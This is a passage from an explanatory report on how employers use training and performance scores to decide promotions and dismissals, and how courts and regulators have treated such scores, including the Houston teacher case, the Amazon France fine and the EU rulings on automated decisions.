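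A small share can still be enough to compare teachers, because a score averages over a whole class. Suppose teachers account for 10% of the variation and everything else varies independently from pupil to pupil. In classes of 25, most of the other influences cancel out, and teachers account for about 74% of the differences between class averages (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/25)). At 1%, they would account for only 20%. In real schools the other influences cancel out less fully, since pupils in one class may live in the same poor neighbourhood or have had the same weak teacher the year before. A value-added model has to adjust for these influences, but can do so only if they are captured in its data.

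The economists Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) make the best-known defence of the scores. In *Response to Rothstein (2014) on "Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers"*, they argue that the scores have little bias and predict teachers' long-term effects on pupils, including whether they go to college. Their main test uses cases where teachers change schools or year groups. They found that when a high-scoring teacher replaced a low-scoring one, pupils' results improved by about the amount the scores predicted.

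Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the Houston teachers, reproduced these results with data from North Carolina but objected to the test. He pointed out that the arrival of better-rated teachers also seemed to raise pupils' results from earlier years, which the new teachers could not have affected. Chetty and colleagues reply that this pattern appears because some of the same test results are used on both sides of the comparison, and that it disappears when they avoid the overlap. A separate team reached the same conclusion in Los Angeles. When questioned in the Houston case, Rothstein agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effect on test results.

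The American Statistical Association found that, in the few studies that assigned teachers to classes at random, a teacher's score correlated positively with the next class's progress, though the correlations were generally below 0.5. The correlation between end-of-course knowledge and job performance is much weaker, at 0.11, though the measures aren't equivalent.

All this research is limited as a guide to dismissals because the studies took place in districts where little depended on the scores, as the association points out. Teachers whose jobs are at risk may spend more time on test preparation or avoid schools where good scores are hard to get. Chetty and colleagues also say that more research is needed on whether high-stakes use makes the scores less informative. SAS, in *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014), said that it agreed with the association's principles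 and that its models largely followed them. But a sound model can still give a particular teacher the wrong score, for example if someone links the wrong pupils to that teacher.

### What the judge decided

The union and nine teachers sued in 2014. Their strongest argument was that they could not check their scores for mistakes. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but the district admitted that this was not enough to work out their own scores. Rothstein, who had much more access to the computer code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either.

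A teacher who found an error might not get it corrected. The district told staff that correcting a score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, called this "house-of-cards fragility". Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' pupils, so a teacher would need everyone's data to check a single score.

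The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. A public employee's job counts as property if the contract has time left to run or allows dismissal only for good cause. Before ending such a job, the employer must follow a fair procedure, which includes explaining the reasons in enough detail for the employee to show any error. Texas law already gave teachers a hearing where they could have a representative, present evidence and question witnesses. Smith thought this was not enough if the main evidence was a number that nobody could check.

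Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith considered the teachers' position worse in one respect, because drug testing is routine while experts still disagree about how to measure good teaching. The district objected that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets. Smith agreed, and said the solution was to overturn the policy without making SAS reveal them.

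The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Accenture and Walmart describe their measures in similar terms. Smith rejected the district's argument. Given its target for removing low scorers, he wrote, it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the scores.

The teachers' three other claims failed. They argued that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers, but courts require very little to establish such a connection, and Smith accepted that governments may use "blunt tools" with marginal results. He also rejected the claim that the system was too vague, since teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. Finally, the teachers argued that aligning supervisors' ratings with the scores denied them equal treatment. Smith found that this did not fit the legal test, which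 concerns how a government classifies people. On this reasoning, a public employer may use a poor measure to help decide which teachers to dismiss, but only if teachers have a meaningful way to check whether their scores were calculated correctly.

The ruling of 4 May 2017 allowed the procedural claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled that October. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for termination. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, adds that the district would set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals.

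The settlement did not ban value-added scores. According to AFT, the district could use them in dismissals again if teachers could independently test and challenge them. Because the case ended before a trial or an appeal, other courts can find Smith's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Why the ruling stops at public employers

The due-process rule restricts governments, so it doesn't apply to private companies. If a private school in Houston had bought the same software and dismissed Grace over the same secret score, she would have had no constitutional claim against it. Staff at Accenture, Amazon and Walmart have no such claim either. Most private employees in the United States also work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Some others have a union contract that requires good cause for dismissal, and they may be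 able to challenge a score in arbitration.

Even for public employees, the rule may not cover much beyond dismissal. Smith's opinion mentions a 2016 Tennessee case in which teachers lost bonuses because of value-added scores, and the court held that they had no property interest in a bonus. If a public employee missed a promotion because of a training score, a claim could well fail for the same reason.

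### Scores that discriminate

Private employers must obey discrimination law. If a selection measure rejects one group, such as women or Black employees, much more often than another, Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act requires the measure to be related to the job and necessary for the business. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

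Suppose Hanna's insurer were American and most of its part-time staff were women. Counting login days without adjusting for working hours would then hold women back from promotion, and the insurer would have to explain what logging in to a training site has to do with handling claims. Evidence that the score predicts job performance could decide such a case. But if the score were equally bad for everyone, discrimination law would give Hanna no claim.

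California's discrimination law has explicitly covered automated systems since 1 October 2025. The rules apply to employers with five or more employees, at least one of them in California, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*. They include systems that only help a human decide, so an employer can't avoid them by having a manager approve the result. The rules would cover a composite training score used for promotion or dismissal if software calculates it. If a manager just looks at a list of completed training, that is less clearly an automated decision, but the ordinary ban on discrimination would still apply.

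Employers must also keep automated-decision data for at least four years, which would help an employee reconstruct an old score. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) warns that tests or puzzle games that reveal a disability may be unlawful medical inquiries. Timed quizzes and headset assessments could raise this problem. A headset that records slow reactions or unusual eye movements, for example, could reveal a medical condition the employer had no right to ask about.

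Illinois has had a similar law since 1 January 2026. It bans the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to tell staff when they use AI in such decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) lists promotion, discipline and termination among the decisions covered. The duty to give notice comes from the law itself, but in May 2026 the state proposed more detailed rules that would require the notice to describe how an employer uses the technology and what kinds of data it considers. Public comment on those rules ran until 29 June, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026).

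The law firm Ogletree Deakins reads the Illinois definition of AI as including any machine-based system whose outputs influence employment decisions. A tool that predicts which employees have leadership potential from their course records clearly fits. Hanna's score is a harder case, because the definition refers to systems that infer from the data they receive how to produce an output. Her employer could argue that a fixed weighted average doesn't infer anything. Raw login counts that a panel reads would probably fall outside the law for the same reason, unless an AI system interprets or ranks them first. An employee who thinks the law applies can file a charge with the state or sue, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*.

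### California and Colorado from January 2027

A second set of Californian rules covers automated decisions whether or not they discriminate, and employers must comply from 1 January 2027. According to Argento, Gordon and Ray in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, the rules generally cover for-profit businesses that operate in California and either have annual revenue above $26.6 million or process large amounts of personal data. The rules apply to decisions on promotion, demotion, pay and termination, among others. The technology doesn't have to be AI, so even a simple threshold like the insurer's 75 points could count.

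But the rules apply only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by giving the decision to someone who understands the score, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. The rules would cover the insurer's software if it automatically removed everyone with an amber label from a promotion list, but not if an HR manager read all 14 applications and used the score as one consideration. Accenture's login counts would also fall outside the rules if promotion panels really treat the counts as one input and can depart from them.

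The Houston district made the same "one factor" argument, and a judge tested it against years of internal documents. A Californian employer will often decide for itself whether the argument holds. In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity*, privacy and labour advocates object that an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone it uses the tool, so neither workers nor the regulator can challenge its view. They conclude that the narrower definition leaves workers "effectively dropped from protection". The regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it wanted to start with the riskiest uses and make the rules simpler for businesses, and that it may widen the definition later.

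Employers may have to assess the privacy risks of certain automated processing that relies on systematic observation of employees, even when a human makes the decision. Software that tracks people's training and app use for months to predict their performance could require such an assessment. However, this duty is mainly a matter between the employer and the regulator, and it doesn't give employees a way to contest a score.

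When the rules on automated decisions do apply, the employer must explain in advance what the system does and which data affect the result. The employee can opt out of an automated promotion or termination decision, unless the employer offers an appeal to a human who can change the decision. Employees can also ask what their result was, how the system reached it and how the employer used it, which is similar to the EU's right to an explanation. Argento and colleagues note that the employer can leave out trade secrets. A Californian employee with a secret score like Grace's could therefore learn the score and the general logic but still be unable to check the calculation.

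Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI act before it took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 neither version restricts employers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps requirements on notice, records and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so an employee could complain but not sue under it.

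Colorado's test is wider than California's in one way. A tool only has to "materially influence" a decision, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), and it must process personal data to produce something like a prediction, recommendation or classification. Hanna's amber label is a classification, and it kept her off the shortlist. A Colorado employer would probably have to comply in her case even if a human drew up the list, and the same would be true if the label led to a dismissal. A bare count of logins or finished courses is not obviously any of these outputs, but it would become one if the software sorted employees into "adopters" and "non-adopters" and managers relied on the result.

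### Is a worker's score a consumer report?

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 could give private-sector employees something closer to what the Houston teachers wanted. Besides credit checks, it covers reports that companies supply to employers for decisions on hiring, promotion, reassignment or retention. Some worker advocates argue that these reports include an outside supplier's scores of employees.

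If they are right, the employer needs the employee's written permission to obtain the score and must normally give the employee a copy before using it to refuse them a promotion or dismiss them. If the employee disputes the information, the supplier has to investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. This would be expensive for a supplier that can correct one person's score only by recalculating everyone's, as in Houston.

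The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, supported this interpretation in guidance in October 2024. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Act did not change, so employees can still make the argument in court.

Most training data would fall outside the Act even if the argument succeeds. The Act applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others. An employer that adds up its own records doesn't do this, so the Act wouldn't cover Hanna's score or Accenture's login counts. It is more likely to cover the Mentor app, because eDriving calculates drivers' scores and supplies them to the contractors that employ the drivers. But the Act exempts reports that contain only information from the reporting company's own dealings with a person, and eDriving could argue that it passes on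 only what its app recorded. The argument would be stronger against a supplier that combined an employee's course results with data from previous employers or other outside sources and sold the employer a rating.

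## The French fine over Amazon's warehouse data

Unlike the US credit-reporting law, the EU's GDPR covers an employer's own records about its staff. It applies to public and private employers, whether or not the result discriminates against anyone. On 27 December 2023 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million under the GDPR. The data came from employees' hand-held scanners, and Amazon used it partly to coach employees, identify their training needs and appraise them every week. Two years later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million because it disagreed with the CNIL about which parts of the system were illegal.

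### What the scanners recorded

Warehouse employees used their scanners to record tasks such as putting an item on a shelf or packing it. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the authority's summary of its decision, Amazon stored data from every scan and used it to calculate indicators of each employee's work quality, productivity and inactivity.

The CNIL objected to three indicators in particular. "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when someone scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that very fast scanning leads to mistakes. "Idle time" flagged gaps of ten minutes or more between scans, and "latency under ten minutes" flagged gaps of between one and ten minutes.

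According to CNIL, supervisors could see data on individual employees in real time. Amazon also kept all the data and indicators on both employees and temporary workers for 31 days. If someone scanned 1,500 items a shift and worked 22 shifts in that period, Amazon would hold 33,000 timed records of their work. A manager could ask about a seven-minute gap from three weeks earlier, which the employee would probably have forgotten.

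### How much data each purpose needed

Despite the size of the fine, the CNIL agreed that the demands of Amazon's business could justify using scanners to manage it. It then assessed how much data Amazon needed for each of its purposes. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data necessary for its purpose.

One purpose was to manage stock and orders in real time, which included coaching employees who were having difficulty and moving people to busier tasks. The CNIL accepted live data for this because supervisors can use it to see who needs help now. It found that they didn't also need every detail of the past month, and that a selection of aggregated data, such as weekly figures, would be enough.

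Amazon also used the data to plan work, appraise employees weekly and train them. The CNIL accepted these purposes too, but again found the data too detailed. Weekly statistics for each employee would show whether they had mastered a task, what training they needed and whether they were improving. Neither appraisal nor training justified recording every period of inactivity longer than ten minutes.

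"Aggregated" here means added up over time for each named employee. A manager could see that one employee stored 210 items an hour last week and another 240, and appraise them on that basis, but couldn't ask the slower one about a particular pause on Thursday. The CNIL's alternative would have made the monitoring less detailed while still allowing Amazon to score its employees.

The CNIL's other main objection was to Amazon's legal basis for processing the data. The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data only on one of six grounds, and Amazon relied on its "legitimate interests". For this ground, the organisation must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The CNIL found that the three indicators failed this test because Amazon already had many other real-time indicators to protect quality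 and safety, and these three tracked workers so closely that they might have to justify any interruption in their work.

In setting the fine, CNIL considered that the system put several thousand people under continuous pressure and gave Amazon an advantage over its competitors. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024) put the amount at 3% of Amazon's turnover in France. The fine also covered lesser breaches. Until April 2020, Amazon did not make sure temporary workers received its privacy policy, and several people shared one weak password for the video-surveillance software.

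### What changed on appeal

Amazon disagreed with the decision from the start (Insurance Journal, 2024) and appealed in March 2024. Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* quotes the company as calling the CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect". The Conseil d'État ruled on 23 December 2025 that all three indicators had a valid legal basis. The table compares the CNIL's objections with the court's reasons, as the trade publication PPC Land reports them.

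| Indicator | The CNIL's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stow Machine Gun | Tracks storage work to the nearest second | Flags possible errors in one of four main tasks and doesn't make anyone work at a set speed |
| Idle time | Employees may have to justify any interruption | Responds only to more than ten minutes without a scan and doesn't govern legally required breaks |
| Latency under ten minutes | Employees may have to justify even very short interruptions | Covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

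The CNIL's summary omits that the latency indicator was limited to the time around breaks. Both descriptions can be right if the software looked for gaps of one to ten minutes only at those times. It would then have detected workers who stopped early or came back late, and the CNIL's concern about very short interruptions would apply to a much smaller part of the day.

When assessing intrusion, the CNIL considered how it feels to work when any pause might need an explanation, while the court considered what triggers each indicator. The court's approach is easier for employers to follow, because they can design an alert that responds only to specific events. But the court seems to have assessed the indicators one at a time, although an employee is subject to all of them at once.

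The court agreed with the CNIL about storage. The GDPR requires an employer to prove that it needs the data, and Amazon could not show why it needed each indicator for 31 days to reassign, advise or appraise people. The court called this "serious negligence". ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of European administrative courts, says the breach was keeping the indicators without differentiation for a variety of purposes. Amazon might have had a better case if it had set a separate period for each indicator, such as a day for scanning errors and a month for weekly totals.

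Commentary from before the appeal can mislead employers. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* read the CNIL's decision as confirming that Amazon's surveillance of warehouse workers was illegitimate. The indicators are now lawful in France, but the blanket storage is still unlawful. The court declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, so authorities in other member states could still take the CNIL's view.

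### Quiz results in a redundancy round

The Amazon case was about how much data an employer may use for a given purpose. The CNIL did not list purpose limitation among the breaches, and *Employee monitoring* (2024), a summary from the EDPB, the board of European data-protection authorities, includes lawfulness and data minimisation among its keywords. With training records, the employer often has to establish first whether it may use the data for a new purpose at all.

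Suppose the insurer Hanna works for has to make six of its 60 claims handlers redundant, and HR selects the six with the lowest average quiz marks from the January modules. Piet is selected because he averaged 74, while Hanna keeps her job with an average of 92. The insurer had told staff that the records would help trainers see who needed support.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. It doesn't assign them weights, so the insurer has to consider them together and be able to defend its conclusion.

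The first factor is the link between the two purposes. The insurer can argue that both concern how well people know their job. But the low mark now being used as a reason to dismiss Piet was a reason to help him in January. Using the marks to decide who should take a follow-up course would be much closer to the original purpose.

The context matters too, especially the relationship between the organisation and the people whose data it holds. Employees can't easily refuse training that their employer requires, and these employees had been told that the results were for support. Someone who believes that may try a hard module early, or answer honestly instead of looking up the answer. Piet may have rushed the quizzes because he had claims to settle and nothing seemed to depend on his marks, and he could hardly have expected to lose his job over them.

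The nature of the data is the factor that most favours the insurer. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive categories such as health and trade-union membership, and a quiz mark normally isn't in one of them. Related records can be, for example if the LMS notes that an employee gets extra time because of a disability. Ordinary answers are still personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was true of the exam script of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, which gave candidates a way to see their answers and the examiner's comments. The court added that the right to correct inaccurate data doesn't let a candidate correct wrong answers afterwards, so Piet could ask to see his answers but not to change them.

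The consequences count heavily against the insurer, because the original use could lead to a reminder or extra help, while the new one leads to dismissal. Course quizzes also predict job performance so weakly that the choice would be only slightly better than a lottery.

The last factor is safeguards, such as encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), which the GDPR mentions. Encryption protects the marks from outsiders, but Piet's problem is what HR does with them. Pseudonymisation can't help much because HR needs to know whom to dismiss. More useful safeguards would be leaving out modules unrelated to the remaining jobs, telling people their marks in advance and letting them explain or retake a quiz. These would make the selection fairer, but they wouldn't change what the insurer told staff in January.

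Together, the factors make the new use very probably incompatible. The insurer has a much stronger case for using the same marks to find which modules confuse people, or to offer courses to handlers whose jobs are about to change.

An employer could try to avoid the problem by announcing every possible use at the start. If the January notice had said that marks might count in a redundancy round, redundancy selection would have been an original purpose and the insurer wouldn't need the compatibility test. But a vague phrase such as "for HR purposes" wouldn't be enough, because the GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit. And if the notice were clear, fewer people would admit to not knowing something, so the trainers would have a poorer idea of who needed help.

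### A legal basis, and no more data than necessary

Even with a clear notice, the insurer would need a legal basis for using the marks. French dismissal law gives employers some support, because those choosing among staff for economic redundancies must consider professional qualities as well as family responsibilities, length of service and difficulty in finding new work. An employer that may have to defend its assessment of professional qualities in court will understandably want stronger evidence than a manager's impression. German law gives less support because it bases the choice on length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, although an employer can exempt people whose knowledge, skills or performance it particularly needs.

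Neither law requires an employer to use quiz marks, so the insurer would probably have to rely on legitimate interests, as Amazon did. Keeping capable staff is a genuine interest, but the insurer would have to show that the marks are necessary for it, which makes their predictive validity a legal matter as well as a practical one. If the marks are a poor predictor of how well people handle claims, and the insurer already has their claims work and two supervisors who know it, the marks are hard to defend as necessary. Employees also have a right to object to processing on this ground, and the insurer would then have to stop unless it could show compelling reasons that override the employee's interests.

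A job-knowledge test designed for the remaining posts would be easier to justify, because such tests predict performance much better than course quizzes. The insurer could also tell everyone in advance what the test was for, so nobody would take it thinking it was only for support.

Data minimisation would then limit what HR could see. HR might need each person's result on the relevant topics, but not the number of attempts, the time of day or the seconds spent on each question. Many learning systems can store all of these details, which are similar in granularity to Amazon's scanner data. The trainer may have a use for them, since a question that everyone answers slowly may be badly worded. This is a reason to let the trainer see them for a few weeks, but not to keep them for years in case HR wants them.

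The Conseil d'État's ruling suggests that employers should consider storage separately for each kind of record. An employer may need a fire-safety certificate for as long as it is valid, and perhaps longer if a regulator could ask for it. The employer has little reason to keep wrong answers from the practice quiz once the employee has passed. Many employers set a single retention period for everything in the LMS. This is simple to manage, but it is similar to what Amazon did with its indicators.

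The GDPR's requirements for compatible purposes, a legal basis and data minimisation apply even if a manager makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 concerns only decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Why consent rarely helps

The GDPR lets an organisation skip the compatibility test if the person consents to the new purpose, so the insurer might email its 60 claims handlers to ask permission to use their quiz marks. But consent is valid only if it is freely given, and under the GDPR an organisation shouldn't rely on it where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. Employees are in a very weak position to refuse when their employer is about to choose whom to dismiss.

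Refusing would also suggest to HR that an employee has a low mark, because Hanna has no reason to withhold her 92 and the other high scorers will probably agree too. Someone with an 80 would rather show it than be taken for a 60, so they agree as well, which makes HR more suspicious of those who are left. If Piet refuses in order to protect his mark, he gives HR good reason to guess it. In the end nearly everyone may sign, including people who would have preferred that nobody's marks counted.

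Consent is impractical for the insurer as well, because employees can withdraw it at any time. If Piet consented, saw his name on the list and then withdrew his consent, the insurer would have to stop using his mark. It would have to compare 59 people with marks and one without, and it couldn't lawfully punish him for the missing mark.

Consent can work when employees lose nothing by refusing. The European authorities' 2020 guidelines on consent give the example of a film crew recording part of an office, where employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. A training department could similarly ask for volunteers to try a new module while a course designer watches, as long as it doesn't tell their managers who said no.

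## Automated decisions and the right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Losing a promotion probably counts as similarly serious, since it can cost someone a higher salary for years, but a reminder to finish a course does not.

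The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, explains that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, so it protects employees even if they have never objected. An employer may fully automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the employee, authorised by law, or done with the employee's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employee can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

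Most disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR are about the word "solely", because the article covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Nearly every employer has somebody sign a dismissal letter or a promotion list, so the article would protect almost nobody if a signature were enough to avoid it. But a decision isn't solely automated just because a manager looked at a spreadsheet before making it.

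### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

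The court disagreed and treated the score itself as an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it. The law firm TLT lists the three conditions the court applied: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a significant effect. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human help, and a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

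The Court's main reason was that people like OQ would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could explain the score but said it had made no decision, and the bank, which made the final decision, usually couldn't explain the score.

### From loans to jobs

Article 22 covers more than credit decisions. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example, alongside the automatic refusal of a credit application. Hanna's score also resembles the one SCHUFA produced for OQ because both count as profiling, although SCHUFA's was a forecast and Hanna's is an average of past activity.

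The number of parties is a more serious difference. The court in SCHUFA referred to three: the agency, the bank and the customer. Hanna's insurer both calculates the score and makes the decision, so she knows whom to ask, and an employer could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. This would probably not help the employer much, because a court dealing with one organisation doesn't need to treat the score as a separate decision. It can ask directly whether the insurer's decision was automated in practice, and the concern about people approving scores without reviewing them is just as strong.

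The parallel with SCHUFA is closer when an outside company calculates the score, as eDriving does for the contractors that deliver for Amazon. But many training suppliers process data only on the employer's instructions, and the GDPR then makes the employer responsible, whereas SCHUFA was responsible for its own scoring.

The remaining question is how strongly the employer relied on the score. HR shortlisted only applicants with a green label, so Hanna's amber label excluded her automatically. Even careful human review of the green applicants' files would not have changed this. Her rejection very probably falls under Article 22, even though an HR manager approved the shortlist and a person made the final appointment.

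The insurer would then need one of the exceptions. Consent is rarely valid in employment, and no law requires this kind of shortlist. The insurer could claim that automation was necessary for the new contract. An employer with 14,000 applicants would have a better argument for this, but the insurer had only 14, and somebody could have read all their files in an afternoon.

### What the employer has to explain

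In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the earlier SCHUFA ruling had settled when a score counts as a decision, but not how much detail people could demand about it.

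The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A mathematical formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it, and the company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. One suitable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The insurer could explain Hanna's score in a few lines by listing her completed modules, quiz average and login days, with the maximum and the weight for each. It could add that one more completed module would have raised her score from 73.1 to 75.1, assuming the same quiz average, and that two more login days would have raised it to 76.1. Either change would have earned her a green label. She would also see that the insurer had not adjusted her login days for part-time work, which she could not learn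 from a statement that the score "reflects engagement with learning".

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law supported its position by generally denying people a right of access if disclosure would endanger a business secret, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the matter in advance with such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. This review can take place in closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's digest of the case, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*.

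This is less than the Houston teachers wanted, since an employee may never be able to recalculate the score. But someone independent can examine what the employer withholds, whereas a Californian employer can simply leave out trade secrets. The same procedure covers other people's data, which matters for rankings because an employee's place depends on colleagues' scores as well as their own.

The ruling applies to employment more easily than SCHUFA does, because employees and customers have the same right of access. However, it is only clear that the ruling applies when the decision falls under Article 22. If a human really made the decision, Hanna could still get a copy of her data, including the score, but her right to an explanation of how it was calculated would be less certain. The AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

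### The Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch judges had already applied Article 22 to decisions about workers. On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers worked in Britain, but the companies that handled their data were in the Netherlands.

The case closest to an ordinary dismissal concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, the drivers received a notice but no personal contact, could no longer work through Uber and lost a good deal of income. They wanted to know what data and reasoning had led to the closures. Uber replied that Article 22 didn't apply because its own staff had investigated.

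A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation in 2021. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021), the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. The appeal court looked for evidence and found that, in some of the dismissals, Uber had not shown what its reviewers contributed, what qualifications and knowledge they had, or that anyone had discussed the accusations with the driver. It concluded that the reviewers' involvement had been little more than symbolic. In its commentary *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati considers the ruling important for its specific guidance on genuine human involvement.

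The other two cases covered everyday management. According to WageIndicator, Uber drivers asked about advance pricing, average ratings and "batched matching", which pairs groups of drivers and passengers, while Ola drivers asked about ride allocation, a "fraud probability score" and the "earning profile" kept on each driver. In *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR) explains that the court recognised a right to the logic behind the matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing systems. Automated decisions about who gets work and at what price can therefore be serious enough to fall under Article 22, even if nobody loses their job.

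Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber also invoked trade secrets, which the court rejected as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered penalty payments of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The case concerned two dismissed drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The court imposed the penalties to enforce the duty to disclose, without deciding whether the drivers had committed fraud.

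The test in SCHUFA is how strongly the decision depends on the score, and the test in the Uber dismissals case is what the human reviewer contributed. An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 should be able to pass both.

### A promotion panel with a ranked list

Suppose a company fills eight senior posts from 40 candidates each year. Software ranks the candidates by completed courses and logins to an AI tool, and a panel of three managers meets for an hour to choose.

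The company could start by checking past decisions. "Almost all cases" is weaker evidence here than it was for loans, because most candidates fail whatever the panel does. A panel that ignored the ranking would still turn down about 80% of the people outside the top eight. The successful candidates are more informative. By chance, an average of 1.6 of the eight people promoted would come from the top eight on the list. If all eight come from there five years in a row, the panel is almost certainly following the ranking.

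Between these extremes the figures are ambiguous. If five of the eight people promoted each year are in the top eight, the panel may be relying on the ranking, or good candidates may also take more courses. The company could test this by giving a second panel the same files without the ranking. If the second panel chooses mostly the same people, the ranking has little effect on the decisions. If it chooses very different people, the first panel will have trouble explaining what its own judgment added to the ranking.

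The hour-long meeting is also too short, because it allows 90 seconds for each candidate, which is enough to read out a rank but not to assess someone's work. Under the European data-protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. A junior HR employee who can only confirm the list lacks the authority, and a director who does not know what the logins measure lacks the competence.

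In a real review, the managers would read the candidates' files and form a view before seeing the ranking. They would know the limits of login counts, including the disadvantage for part-time staff. A candidate near the cut-off could explain a low figure, which the dismissed Uber drivers had no chance to do in person. The panel would then write down reasons other than the ranking itself, such as "has not yet led a client project, which this post requires". These notes would also help the company if a candidate later disputed its account.

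The panel also needs to see everyone. If the software forwards only the top 20, the other 20 have received an automated refusal, however carefully the managers consider the people they do see.

Employers can reasonably object that a panel departing from a good test on a hunch may choose worse people or favour its friends. Whether Article 22 applies depends on the part a score plays in the decision, regardless of the score's quality. A company that consistently follows a well-validated job-knowledge test may therefore come under the rule, while one that vaguely considers a worthless login count does not. The second company must still meet the GDPR's other requirements, including purpose limitation.

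The company can also give the test result a fixed role alongside structured interviews and evidence of past work, and let candidates challenge mistakes. The panel should give reasons when it departs from the ranking, but it doesn't need to promote a weaker candidate occasionally just to look independent.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

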